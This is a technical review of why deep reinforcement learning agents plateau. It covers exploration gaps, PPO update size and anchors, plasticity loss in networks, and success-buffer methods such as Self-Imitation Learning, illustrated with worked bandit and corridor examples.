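Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed a way to separate failures of exploration from failures of learning. Rank the episodes in a training run by return and average the best 5 per cent:

$$V_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\tau\,\in\,\text{top }k} R(\tau), \qquad k = \frac{|D|}{20}.$$

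Here D is the set of recorded episodes and R(τ) is the total reward of episode τ. The gap is V_best minus the average return of the learned policy. One version of the gap uses every episode since training began, and another uses only recent ones. Berseth interprets a large gap as a sign that the agent has failed to learn from good experience, and a small gap as a sign that it needs better experience.

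The clumsy agent in the corridor game shows how the measure works. In 100 typical episodes, it collects five coins once, two coins 90 times and none nine times, for an average return of 1.85. Its best five episodes return 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2, an average of 2.6, so the gap between the two averages is 0.75.

Berseth tested PPO and DQN on tasks including Atari games, simplified versions of them called MinAtar, and simulated robots, with four random seeds per experiment. DQN, which Double DQN refines, keeps recent experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly, so it has a better chance than PPO of learning from a rare success. On many of the harder tasks, the best episodes scored two to three times as much as the learned policy, and longer training often did not narrow the gap. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, which PPO learns easily, there was almost no gap.

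In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with very sparse rewards, the learned policy's return stayed near zero although the agent had recorded many much better episodes. (A2C, another actor-critic method, likewise picked up a key in this game without learning to do so again reliably.)

To compare algorithms across games, Berseth divided each gap by the difference in performance between the best episodes and the untrained policy. On a representative set of five Atari games, the result was about 0.68 for recent episodes, so the agents had improved by only about a third of that difference.

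Berseth found that adding a novelty bonus widened the gap. The bonus, random network distillation, gives extra reward in states where one network poorly predicts the output of another, fixed network. PPO's returns improved on the tasks tested, but its best episodes improved by more. Larger networks also widened the gap. In two Atari games, DQN's gap was much larger with an 18-layer network than with the usual small one, and PPO's gap on HalfCheetah grew as Berseth added layers. If the gap measures wasted experience, agents with better exploration or larger networks waste more of it.

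### How much of the gap is luck?

The best episodes in a noisy sample always score above the sample's average. Suppose a corridor ends in a chest that is equally likely to hold 0 or 10 coins, and the coins are the only reward. An agent that always opens the chest is optimal and averages 5 coins. Its best 5 per cent of episodes average 10, so the measure shows a twofold gap even though the agent has nothing left to learn.

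More ordinary games can also produce gaps of this size. If returns follow a bell curve, the best 5 per cent average about two standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation half as large as the mean gives a twofold gap. If an agent scores at a steady rate and has a constant small chance of dying at each step, its returns are roughly exponentially distributed, and the best 5 per cent average four times the mean. Many Atari games resemble the second case. HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length, so luck affects its returns less, and its small gap fits this explanation as well as Berseth's.

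The novelty-bonus result has the same weakness. An agent that tries more varied behaviour will usually get more varied returns, which would widen the gap even if its ability to learn from experience were unchanged.

To rule out randomness in the game as the cause of a high score, Berseth tested DQN on deterministic versions of MinAtar Space Invaders and Breakout, where repeating the actions of the best episode earns the same score again. In both games, the best episode scored well above the agent's average.

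But the agent adds randomness too. DQN occasionally takes a random action to explore, and one such action can ruin a good episode. When Berseth switched these actions off, the Breakout policy nearly matched the average of its best 5 per cent of episodes. Exploration noise had therefore caused most of the gap between the policy's training scores and its best episodes, and the agent had learned more than its training scores reflected. In Space Invaders, Berseth still found a large difference between the best episode and the policy without random actions.

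The Space Invaders result is good evidence that DQN can fail to learn behaviour it has found and could repeat. The evidence for PPO is weaker because both deterministic tests used DQN. PPO's gaps are probably due partly to successes the agent didn't learn to repeat and partly to luck, in unknown proportions. Even if luck played no part in a gap, we still wouldn't know why the agent failed to learn.

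### Updates too large for their noise

In one explanation, Beukman and colleagues divide PPO into two loops. The inner loop is the gradient steps on one batch, and the outer loop is the repeated cycle of collecting a batch and updating the policy. They treat each pass of the outer loop as a single step of noisy optimisation. The step size is how much the policy changes between batches, and the noise is the difference between the changes that look good on the batch and those that would raise the expected return.

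Their comparison problem shows why this can produce a plateau. The task is to minimise the squared length of a vector **x** with 50 coordinates, using gradients with added random noise of standard deviation 3/√50 in each coordinate. With step size η, every update shrinks the distance to the optimum by a factor of 1 − 2η but also adds noise in proportion to η. The two effects balance at a typical distance of

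$$1.5\,\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}}.$$

For η = 0.1, this distance is 0.5. The vector keeps moving by large amounts but on average gets no closer. For η = 0.01, the distance is 0.15, though getting there takes about ten times as many steps. Averaging four gradient samples per step would halve either distance. Smaller steps and more data per step are therefore both remedies for this kind of plateau.

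To adjust PPO's step size, Beukman and colleagues used PPO-EWMA, which Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, had developed for a different purpose. The old policy has two roles in PPO's objective: it is the denominator of the importance weights, and it is the anchor that clipping keeps the new policy near. Only the importance weights need the policy that collected the data. PPO-EWMA therefore uses a separate anchor, π_prox:

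$$L = \hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\right)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}.$$

After each gradient step, the algorithm updates the anchor's parameters by θ_prox ← βθ_prox + (1 − β)θ, which makes them a moving average of the network's recent parameters. The mean age of the averaged parameters, called the centre of mass, is 1/(1 − β) − 1 gradient steps, or 1,024 steps for β = 1024/1025. An older anchor restrains changes to the policy more strongly.

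Hilton and colleagues checked that the old policy's two roles are separate by training PPO on outdated data from 16 procedurally generated games. When a single policy served both roles, even slightly outdated data reduced performance, whichever of the two old policies they used. With a separate policy for each role, performance barely fell until the data were about eight collection rounds old, or more than 500,000 game steps.

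Beukman and colleagues trained PPO-EWMA to control 512 simulated robots with different bodies. With a recent anchor, the success rate levelled off early while the policy kept changing a lot at each update. They loaded saved copies of the stalled agent and continued training with an older anchor. Learning resumed at once, and the agent eventually did as well as agents that had used the older anchor from the start. Switching a good agent to the recent anchor made it fall back to the lower plateau.

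For these robots, the experiment rules out two other explanations. The network could still learn, since the same weights went on to improve, and the agent could still collect useful data without a novelty bonus. Tuning the inner loop's learning rate did not fix the problem either. With a centre of mass of only 8, performance stayed well below the best at every rate tested.

The anchor averages recent policies, regardless of how well they scored. Pulling the policy toward the anchor can stop erratic movement but can't bring back a rare success that the agent has stopped producing.

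### More data for each change

Beukman and colleagues combine step size and batch size in the data-to-divergence ratio:

$$\text{DDR}=\frac{\text{number of transitions in the batch}}{\text{KL divergence between the old and new policies}}.$$

The standard setting runs 2,048 environments for 256 steps each, which gives 524,288 transitions (recorded steps) per batch. If the update moves the policy by a divergence of 0.01, the ratio of transitions to divergence is about 52 million. At a divergence of 0.04, it is about 13 million. In the robot experiments, runs with low ratios plateaued early, and runs with high ratios learned slowly. The best ratio rose with the amount of training, because longer runs have time for slower learning and benefit more from the better final performance it allows.

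Running more environments in parallel raises the ratio because each batch contains more data and the policy changes less for every transition collected. The researchers recommend keeping the learning rate and minibatch size fixed and taking more gradient steps per batch. On difficult robotic-hand tasks, cutting an earlier study's minibatches from about 98,000 transitions to 16,000 was enough to improve PPO substantially.

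The largest test used Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics environment that generates its own control tasks. Performance in the earlier standard setup, with 2,048 parallel environments, levelled off within ten billion steps and then declined. With 1,048,576 environments on 128 GPUs, the agent kept improving up to a trillion steps and reached a much higher success rate.

A million environments also contain more varied tasks, which might explain some of the improvement. However, experiments with 8,192 environments support the step-size explanation. Using an older anchor delayed the plateau in those experiments. Lowering the learning rate also delayed it, but made training too slow to be practical. Searching through more generated tasks for useful ones did not help on its own. The fact that a lower learning rate helped suggests that the inner and outer loops are less independent in Kinetix than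 in the robot experiments.

A fixed batch size may also be wasteful. Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, measures how much the agent's actions change between updates and enlarges the batch as the changes get smaller. Small batches then let the policy change quickly early in training, and larger ones make later updates more precise.

Beukman and colleagues limit their analysis to tasks with dense rewards, where small changes in the policy usually produce small changes in return. This limit matters in the corridor game, where going right has a negative advantage for the clumsy agent. With a huge batch, the agent would estimate that advantage more accurately and lower the probability of going right more reliably. The extra data would help only if the agent learned to avoid the side doors before it stopped visiting them.

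### Networks that stop learning

A network's plasticity is its ability to learn from new data. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define plasticity loss as a previously trained network's final error minus a fresh network's, after both are trained on the same new task with the same budget. Reinforcement learning is prone to plasticity loss even when the environment never changes, because the agent's improvement keeps changing the data it learns from.

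Nikishin and colleagues turned this idea into a test for stalled agents, called plasticity injection. They freeze the final layers of the network, h_θ, and add two identical copies of those layers with new random weights:

$$h_\theta(x) + h_{\theta'_1}(x) - h_{\theta'_2}(x).$$

Only the first copy can learn, so the number of trainable weights stays the same. The two copies cancel at the start, so the injection doesn't immediately change the agent's predictions or behaviour. If the agent then improves faster than an identical agent without the injection, its old weights were probably limiting its learning.

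In the Atari game Phoenix, Double DQN had stopped improving, and plasticity injection doubled its final score. In Space Invaders, the injection helped only late in training. In Assault, the game that required a new action, it had no effect. Nikishin and colleagues tested 57 games with three seeds each, and they consider lost plasticity the most likely, but not certain, explanation for the improvements.

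PPO networks can deteriorate too. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four kinds of simulated robot. They measured the policy network's feature rank, the number of dimensions needed to capture 99 per cent of the variance in its last hidden layer. A low rank means the network represents different states in nearly the same way. The rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot setups (four robots, each tested with two types of neuron). The return also eventually collapsed in three games and on three robots.

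This collapse is different from entropy collapse. In the extreme case, every neuron in the last hidden layer is inactive, so the policy can no longer respond to the state and always gives the same nearly uniform action probabilities. Its entropy is therefore high, and a practitioner who looked only at entropy might conclude that the agent was exploring well.

Clipping doesn't prevent the collapse, because it relies on an update for one state having little effect on others. Suppose a damaged network represents states x and y by the numbers 1 and 3, and one parameter z sets the probability of an action as σ(z) in x and σ(3z) in y. Both probabilities start at 0.5, the action has a positive advantage in both states, and the clipping limit on the ratio of new to old probability is 1.2. The probability in y reaches the limit of 0.6 first, and y stops contributing a gradient. Updates from x keep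 raising z until the probability in x is also 0.6, by which time the probability in y is 0.77, or 1.54 times its starting value. Moalla and colleagues found that PPO's probability ratios went furthest beyond the clipping limits in runs where the network's features were poorest.

They then added a penalty on changes in the network's hidden features between the old policy and the new one. The penalty raised the feature rank, reduced the number of inactive neurons and kept the return from collapsing in the two Atari games they examined most closely. More training passes over each batch had made the collapse come sooner. Beukman and colleagues found that extra passes can also cause plateaus by making the outer step too large, so if an agent recovers with fewer passes, either problem could have been the cause.

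### Lost exploration can look like a damaged network

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) showed that in robot policies that sample actions from a Gaussian, a shrinking width σ can by itself produce the usual signs of lost plasticity. The derivative of log π(a|s) with respect to the mean μ is (a − μ)/σ². Since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, the gradient grows like 1/σ, while the curvature of the objective grows like 1/σ². Measurements on a simulated robot arm closely matched these rates.

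Grieco and colleagues then re-examined Slippery Ant, a standard test in which a four-legged robot's grip on the ground changes every two million steps. Ordinary PPO eventually collapses on this test, but a penalty on large weights, combined with adjusted optimiser settings, prevents the collapse. They noticed that these changes also kept σ from shrinking. When they gave ordinary PPO the same schedule of σ values and none of the other changes, it performed equally well. Reducing the learning rate as σ shrank also prevented the collapse, but the return stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods.

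A second experiment locked one joint of a robot arm after training. Resetting σ to its initial value let the policy adapt within 100 iterations, and policies with this reset also did better than those without it on a real arm. These experiments show that a remedy for lost plasticity may work by restoring exploration. Because the tasks change partway through training, the results don't show that narrow policies cause plateaus in unchanging tasks.

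Other studies find damage that a more random policy might not repair. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO on successive sets of mazes. Networks that kept their old weights did worse on later sets than networks that started afresh, even when every set came from the same distribution. Performance fell most in networks with large weights and many inactive neurons. Gradient size alone did not correlate significantly with performance. Penalties that kept the weights close to their initial values helped. Plasticity injection did worse than no treatment, so it may be a poor test for plasticity loss in PPO, even though it was useful with Double DQN.

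Even when plasticity declines, something else may be the main problem. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three control tasks and trained Soft Actor-Critic, which reuses old data. Plasticity fell most in early training, and periodically resetting the networks helped on the two harder tasks. But under the most difficult noisy conditions, training failed mainly because the critic's value estimates grew out of control.

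### Finding the cause of a particular plateau

The most informative tests start from a saved copy of the stalled agent and change one thing at a time. An unchanged copy should keep training as a control, and each version should run with several random seeds.

| Possible cause | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Too little exploration | Start some episodes beyond the point where the agent stalls | The agent quickly learns to score there, although its own episodes never reached that point |
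| Good episodes not learned | Repeat the actions of the best episodes and compare their returns with the policy's | The repeated actions score consistently higher |
| Updates too large for their noise | Use an older anchor or collect more data per update | The return starts to rise again |
| Lost plasticity | Train the saved network and a fresh one on the same new targets | The saved network ends with a larger error |

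The comparison with the best episodes should use the policy both with and without its exploration noise. In Breakout, this noise accounted for most of the gap. In Slippery Ant, it made one method for preserving plasticity look better than its rivals, but when Grieco and colleagues removed the noise, that method's return was about 20 per cent lower than theirs. If the game itself is random, replaying the actions from a successful episode may fail even if the original success involved skill, because a good player would have adapted to the new circumstances. A failed replay is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

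Bordne and Biedenkapp test plasticity without a new task. They add random offsets to the network's current outputs, train a copy of the network for a fixed number of steps to match these shifted outputs, and record the fraction of the initial error that the training removes. Because the targets stay near the current outputs, the initial error is about the same throughout the agent's training, so results from different times can be compared.

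Indirect signs are less reliable. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) identifies shrinking gradients as one cause of lost plasticity, whereas Grieco and colleagues found that gradients grew as σ fell. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites evidence that no single indicator, including gradient size, fully describes whether a network can still learn. For a policy with discrete actions, checking whether the action probabilities differ between states also helps, since average entropy can't distinguish healthy exploration from the uniform behaviour of a collapsed network.

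If the best episodes do contain repeatable behaviour, a further test is to train a copy of the saved network to imitate them (behaviour cloning) and then let it play. If the copy scores well, the network could still learn the better behaviour, and the likely fault is in how PPO collected, weighted or discarded the evidence for it. If only a fresh network can learn from the same episodes, lost plasticity is the more likely cause.

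## How can a memory of past successes free a trapped policy?

If a stalled network can learn better behaviour from the agent's own best episodes, the agent can use those episodes throughout training. The usual method keeps them in a success buffer B and adds a behaviour-cloning loss to the policy-gradient loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{PG}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim B}\left[-w(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\right].$$

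L_PG is the loss of the underlying method, such as PPO's objective with its sign reversed. The weight w sets how much each recorded action counts, and λ sets the overall strength of cloning. Pham and colleagues use this form with w = 1 and λ = 1. *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) used a similar objective to train a network that writes short computer programs, with separate weights for the policy gradient, cloning and an entropy bonus.

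### How cloning moves a rare action

Suppose the buffer holds action b in some state. Under softmax, raising the logit of an action a changes log π(b) at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log\pi(b)}{\partial\theta(a)} = \mathbb 1[a=b]-\pi(a).$$

With w = 1, cloning therefore raises the recorded action's logit at speed λ(1 − π(b)) and lowers each other action's logit in proportion to that other action's probability. The push on the recorded action becomes small only when the policy already takes that action almost every time. The ordinary gradient moves the same logit at speed π(b)A(b). If π(b) drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the ordinary gradient becomes about a hundred times weaker, while the cloning push grows slightly, from 0.99λ to 0.9999λ.

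The three-armed bandit that Mei and Osband use has rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. With λ = 0.1 and a single pull of the best arm in the buffer, cloning raises the best arm's speed from 0.0085 to 0.1075 and lowers the runner-up's from 0.0376 to 0.0326, so the best arm now rises fastest. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.4, it overtakes the runner-up after about 50 updates, whereas the ordinary gradient needed more than 7,000 to escape. The agent still has to pull the best arm once, which takes 100 pulls on average at the starting probabilities.

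Cloning can also help when the better behaviour is a sequence of actions. In the corridor game, going right has a negative advantage because the clumsy agent gets through on only one attempt in ten. The advantage would turn positive if the agent got through more than 40 per cent of the time, since at 40 per cent the five-coin reward averages two coins, the same as going left. Cloning the five-coin episode raises the probability of going right and of each safe move that followed. Once the success rate passes 40 per cent, the ordinary gradient also raises the probability of going right. The average return may fall before then, because an agent that went right half the time but still got through only once in ten attempts would average 1.25 coins, down from 1.85.

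*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for tasks in which each episode either succeeds or fails. Let p be the probability of success and log π(τ) the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions in episode τ. Then

$$\nabla \log p = \mathbb E\left[\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\mid\text{success}\right], \qquad \nabla p = p\;\mathbb E\left[\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\mid\text{success}\right].$$

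The ordinary policy gradient is the gradient of p, the probability of success, while cloning fresh successes follows the gradient of log p. The two gradients point the same way, but the ordinary one is smaller by a factor of p. If only five coins count as success, p is 0.01 for the clumsy agent, so its ordinary gradient is a hundredth the size of its cloning gradient. The method in that paper averages over the successes in the current batch, so it can't learn from a batch without any, which the clumsy agent often produces. A buffer supplies earlier successes for such batches, but these may differ from the ones the current policy would produce, in which case cloning them follows the gradient of log p only approximately.

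### The policy that cloning aims for

Cloning also changes where training ends up. If a share q(a) of the buffer's entries for a state are action a, the average cloning loss with w = 1 is

$$-\sum_a q(a)\log\pi(a) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

The entropy H(q) doesn't depend on the policy, so minimising this loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the buffer's action distribution to the policy. The loss pushes each logit by λ(q(a) − π(a)), which is zero when the policy matches the buffer. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proves a weighted version, in which cloning moves the policy toward the recorded distribution reweighted by reward, provided that all rewards are positive and each recorded episode is weighted in proportion to its reward.

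Rare actions get a strong push because the forward divergence, KL(q‖π), averages over the recorded actions, so it grows without limit as the policy's probability of taking any of them approaches zero. The reverse divergence, KL(π‖q), averages over the policy's own actions, so an action the policy hardly takes contributes little to the gradient. Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, show that the standard actor-critic update corresponds to a reverse divergence with a target that favours actions of high estimated value. For the same kind of target, they give an example in which reducing the forward divergence makes the policy worse.

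A buffer of inferior actions can keep the policy from ever converging on the best arm. If the buffer held only pulls of the runner-up, the runner-up's logit would rise at 0.1326 and the best arm's at 0.0075, almost 18 times more slowly. When the policy almost always picks the runner-up, the ordinary gradient raises the best arm's logit at about 0.1π(best), while cloning lowers it at λπ(best). If the buffer never changed, any λ of 0.1 or more would make the policy converge on the runner-up. With λ = 0.05 it would settle on an even mix of the two arms, whereas with the ordinary gradient alone it would eventually converge on the best one. In this bandit, the threshold for λ equals the reward gap between the best arm and the cloned arm, which the agent doesn't know.

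Cloning can also average good actions into a bad one. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) describes the forward divergence as mode-covering, meaning that the fitted policy spreads out to cover all the recorded behaviour. A softmax policy can do this by giving two good actions a probability of one half each. But if a robot draws its steering from a single bell curve, and in its successful runs it passed an obstacle equally often on the left, at −1, and on the right, at +1, the best-fitting curve is centred on 0, which steers straight at the obstacle.

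The same paper points out that behaviour cloning matches the action chosen in each recorded state but not how often the agent reaches that state. A cloned policy may therefore choose the right actions along a successful route but be unable to return to it after a mistake.

### Which successes enter the buffer

A memory of past successes can free a trapped policy only if it separates the best behaviour from the merely good. At the bandit's starting probabilities, 1,000 pulls include about 10 of the best arm, 50 of the second-best and 940 of the worst.

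Pham and colleagues store an episode if its return strictly exceeds the 75th percentile of recent returns. Here that percentile is 0.1, so pulls of both good arms are stored, and five in six entries are pulls of the runner-up. Abolafia and colleagues keep only the K highest-scoring programs and discard duplicates. With K = 1, one pull of the best arm permanently replaces the runner-up. *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) also stores ordinary experience, but weights each action by its return minus the critic's value estimate and ignores it if the difference is negative. The value estimate starts at 0.149, so the initial weights are 0.851 for the best arm and 0.751 for the runner-up.

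The table gives the resulting logit speeds for λ = 0.1. For the last row, the buffer contains the good arms in the same one-to-five ratio as under the percentile rule.

| Cloning rule | Best arm | Runner-up | Worst arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cloning | 0.0085 | 0.0376 | −0.0461 |
| Highest return only | 0.1075 | 0.0326 | −0.1401 |
| 75th percentile | 0.0242 | 0.1159 | −0.1401 |
| Return minus value | 0.0219 | 0.0963 | −0.1182 |

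Only the strictest rule makes the best arm's probability rise fastest. The percentile rule makes the probabilities of both good arms rise faster, but the runner-up's still rises almost five times as fast as the best arm's. If the percentile rule's buffer stayed at a one-to-five ratio, the policy would end up choosing the best arm only 41 per cent of the time.

The percentile rule becomes stricter as the policy improves. When the runner-up's share of recent pulls passes a quarter, the threshold rises to 0.9 and only pulls of the best arm can enter the memory. In the corridor game, the threshold is already two coins because 90 episodes in 100 return that amount, so only the five-coin episode exceeds it. The rule therefore works best after the second-best behaviour has become common. Even then, old entries stay until new ones displace them, which can take a long time if the policy rarely pulls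 the best arm.

Weighting by return minus value improves in a similar way. In the one-to-five buffer, the best arm starts with 18 per cent of the total weight. When the value estimate reaches 0.89, each pull of the best arm has a weight of 0.11 and each pull of the runner-up 0.01, so the best arm's share is 69 per cent. At 0.9 the runner-up's weight falls to zero. The best arm's weight is then only 0.1, so cloning raises its logit at a rate of about 0.0017, which is still roughly four times the ordinary gradient's 0.0004 in the runner-up's corner. This improvement requires an accurate critic and a buffer that still contains the old pulls of the best arm.

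If the queue of top-scoring programs is very short, the network can memorise it. Abolafia and colleagues settled on a queue of K = 10 programs after finding that large queues filled up with bad ones. They tested the method on 26 tasks in a programming language with eight commands, running each task 25 times. Cloning alone found a program that passed the training tests in an average of 13.0 runs per task, compared with 3.3 for the policy gradient alone and 8.6 for a genetic algorithm. Cloning combined with the policy gradient scored 12.9, so adding the policy gradient didn't help. A run counted as a success if it found a correct program even once, so the experiment shows that cloning the best programs is an effective way to search, but it doesn't measure how reliably the final policy writes correct programs.

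### Why importance weights bring the problem back

The textbook way to reuse actions from an old policy μ is to multiply each one's gradient by its importance weight, π(a)/μ(a). On average this recovers the ordinary policy gradient exactly:

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\right] = \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\right].$$

The factor π(a) reappears, so the policy again escapes slowly. Le Roux and colleagues note that a model then takes a long time to relearn a good response whose probability has become low.

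Their own method gives successes full weight, as cloning does, and applies importance weights, capped at 1, only to failures. Without those weights, each update would push a recorded failure's logit down at nearly full strength no matter how rare the failure had become, and the logit would fall without limit. Success buffers usually leave failures out partly because this persistence, which makes cloning useful for successes, is destructive when applied to failures.

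Oh and colleagues compared their self-imitation method with an importance-weighted one that sampled from its buffer with the same priorities. Across 49 Atari games, the median score was 138.7 per cent of a human player's for self-imitation, 96.1 per cent for the same actor-critic method without a buffer, and 46.8 per cent for the importance-weighted method. The researchers suspect that the importance weights caused the low score, but the two methods also use different update rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

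A cleaner test comes from Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*. Their network turns a question about a table into a small program and earns a reward if the program produces the right answer. They store the successful programs and split the expected reward into two parts:

$$J = \pi_B\,\mathbb E_{\text{inside}}[R] + (1-\pi_B)\,\mathbb E_{\text{outside}}[R].$$

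Here π_B is the total probability that the current policy gives to the stored programs, and the two averages cover programs inside and outside the buffer. The split is exact, so it introduces no bias, but when the policy is poor, π_B is tiny and the stored successes have almost no effect on training. Liang and colleagues therefore set a minimum value α and use it in place of π_B whenever π_B is smaller.

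In the bandit, with only the best arm in the buffer and α = 0.1, the first term raises that arm's logit at a rate of 0.099, the same as cloning with λ = 0.1. Once the policy chooses that arm more than 10% of the time, the minimum no longer applies and the gradient is unbiased again.

On two sets of table questions, the full method answered 42.3 and 72.2 per cent correctly. Without the minimum weight, it scored below 10 per cent on both, no better than a policy gradient with no memory. Storing successes therefore helped only when they had enough influence on the update. Removing the systematic search that found successful programs also reduced accuracy to below 10 per cent.

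Plain cloning of every top-scoring program reached 36.8 and 70.1 per cent. Liang and colleagues attribute this method's lower accuracy to programs that get the right answer for the wrong reason, such as computing 2 + 2 to find two times two. Their own method reduces this problem by sampling stored programs according to their current probability. However, it still rarely samples an improbable success if the buffer also contains a probable one. If the bandit's buffer held both good arms, the agent would sample the runner-up five times as often as the best arm.

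*Match or Replay* (2026) avoids small importance weights more simply. It adds the highest-return trajectories found so far to each PPO batch and treats them as if the current policy had produced them. This in effect resets the importance weight to 1 at the start of every update. Because of clipping, a very rare action still needs many batches to become common, but the agent doesn't have to rediscover the success each time because every batch includes it.

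### Two meanings of preserving exploration

Pham and colleagues describe their method as preserving exploration, which is true in the sense that cloning keeps the agent able to follow known routes to reward. An agent that can reliably repeat a success also gets more chances to explore from where it ended. Oh and colleagues make this argument for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must pick up a key before it can open a door. Once it picks up the key regularly, random actions are much more likely to lead it through the door.

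Preserving exploration could also mean keeping the policy's choices random, as an entropy bonus does. Cloning usually makes them less random eventually. If the buffer contains one action for each state, the policy that fits it best has zero entropy.

Entropy can rise along the way, however. In the bandit, with the best arm in the buffer, it climbs from 0.25 to about 1.0, close to the maximum of 1.1, as probability leaves the worst arm, and then falls toward zero as the best arm takes over. A brief rise in entropy is therefore to be expected when cloning moves a policy away from a bad action it had settled on, and doesn't mean that the policy will stay random.

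*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) reports such a fall in entropy in a language model learning to use a code interpreter. Under plain self-imitation, the model overfitted the few successes in its buffer, and its entropy collapsed before it had learned to use the tool well. Pham and colleagues measured scores but not entropy, so their experiments can't show that their agents kept acting more randomly than ordinary PPO agents.

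Neither kind of exploration helps an agent that has never succeeded, because its buffer is empty or contains only its best failures. The agent needs another source of new behaviour, such as a novelty bonus.

### Choices that a designer has to make

The methods described so far differ in what they store, what they throw away and how much influence they give it.

| Choice | Options | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
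| Unit | Whole episodes or single transitions | Episodes keep a successful sequence together but include its mistakes. Transitions can leave mistakes out but need a good critic to identify them. |
| Admission | A percentile or the K highest returns | A loose rule fills the buffer quickly but lets in second-best behaviour. A strict rule isolates the best but relies on a few episodes that may have been lucky. |
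| Eviction | Oldest first or lowest return first | Removing the oldest clears out outdated behaviour but can lose a rare success. Removing the lowest keeps that success, and any fluke, indefinitely. |
| Weight | Equal, by return minus value, or by current probability | Equal weights help rare actions most but reinforce bad entries too. Weighting by value depends on the critic. Weighting by probability favours what the policy already does. |

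Buffer size affects how long a past success is kept. For Atari games, Oh and colleagues keep 100,000 transitions, while Pham and colleagues keep 100 and remove the oldest episodes first. A single good Atari episode can easily exceed 100 transitions, so the smaller buffer may lose a rare success soon after the next good episode arrives.

Values of the cloning weight λ are hard to transfer between methods. Abolafia and colleagues got their best results with a weight of 50 alongside the policy gradient and 200 without it, while Oh and colleagues used 1 for Atari games and 0.1 for simulated robots. The effect of a given λ depends on the size of the cloning term relative to the advantages, which varies with the scale of the rewards and how each method normalises them. PPO's clipping doesn't limit a separate cloning loss, so a large λ can move the policy much further in one update than PPO alone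 would allow.

Researchers also disagree about when cloning should be strongest. Oh and colleagues found that their agents sometimes learned fast and then got stuck, and that cloning less often, or with a smaller weight later in training, fixed this in the affected games. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* does the reverse and increases the weight from a small starting value, so that the model doesn't converge on its first crude successes. In the bandit, strong cloning should start as soon as the buffer holds the best arm, because any earlier start favours the runner-up, but in a real task that moment is unknown.

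## What did Self-Imitation Learning show?

Program-synthesis researchers, including Abolafia, Liang and their colleagues, had already trained networks on their own best outputs. In 2018, Oh and colleagues applied this idea to agents that play games and control simulated robots, in a method they called Self-Imitation Learning (SIL). They hypothesised that an agent will explore further if it first learns to repeat the good behaviour it has stumbled on. They also gave a theoretical argument for the imitation loss, which they said the earlier work lacked, and tested the method on dozens of tasks.

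### Two losses and a training loop

SIL stores each state and action with the return R that followed. It adds two losses to those of an ordinary actor-critic method:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\log\pi(a|s)\,(R-V(s))_+, \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \tfrac12\left((R-V(s))_+\right)^2.$$

The subscript + sets negative gaps to zero, so a transition has no effect when its stored return is no higher than the critic's current estimate. When the return is higher, the first loss makes the recorded action more likely and the second raises the estimate, and both effects are stronger when the gap is larger. Imitation of a success therefore fades as the critic's estimate approaches the stored return. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) describes SIL as behaviour cloning weighted by advantage, with prioritised replay.

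Prioritised replay means that the agent draws some stored transitions more often than others. In the Atari experiments, the probability of drawing a transition is proportional to its gap raised to the power 0.6. A correction then shrinks the loss of frequently drawn transitions by dividing it by their probability raised to a power b. With b = 1 the correction would cancel the priorities, but Oh and colleagues used 0.1 in one set of experiments and 0.4 in another. Since the policy loss already contains the gap once, a transition's total influence on the policy grows as

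$$(R-V)_+^{\,1+0.6(1-b)}.$$

In the corridor game, the clumsy agent's value at the start is 1.85. Going right in the one five-coin episode has a gap of 3.15, while going left in each of the 90 two-coin episodes has a gap of 0.15. If the agent drew all transitions equally often, the five-coin episode would supply 19 per cent of the total weight at that first decision. Prioritised replay raises its share to 41 per cent with b = 0.4 and to 55 per cent with b = 0.1.

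For Atari games, Oh and colleagues combined SIL with A2C in the following cycle:

1. Sixteen copies of the game run for five steps each, which gives 80 new transitions.
2. Whenever a game ends, the agent works out the return from every step of the episode and adds the whole episode to the buffer.
3. A2C makes one ordinary update from the 80 new transitions.
4. SIL makes four updates, each from 512 stored transitions.

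The agent processes about 26 stored transitions for every new one. The buffer stores both failures and successes, but a transition contributes to the learning update only if its return exceeds the agent's current value estimate.

### When is a past return a lower bound?

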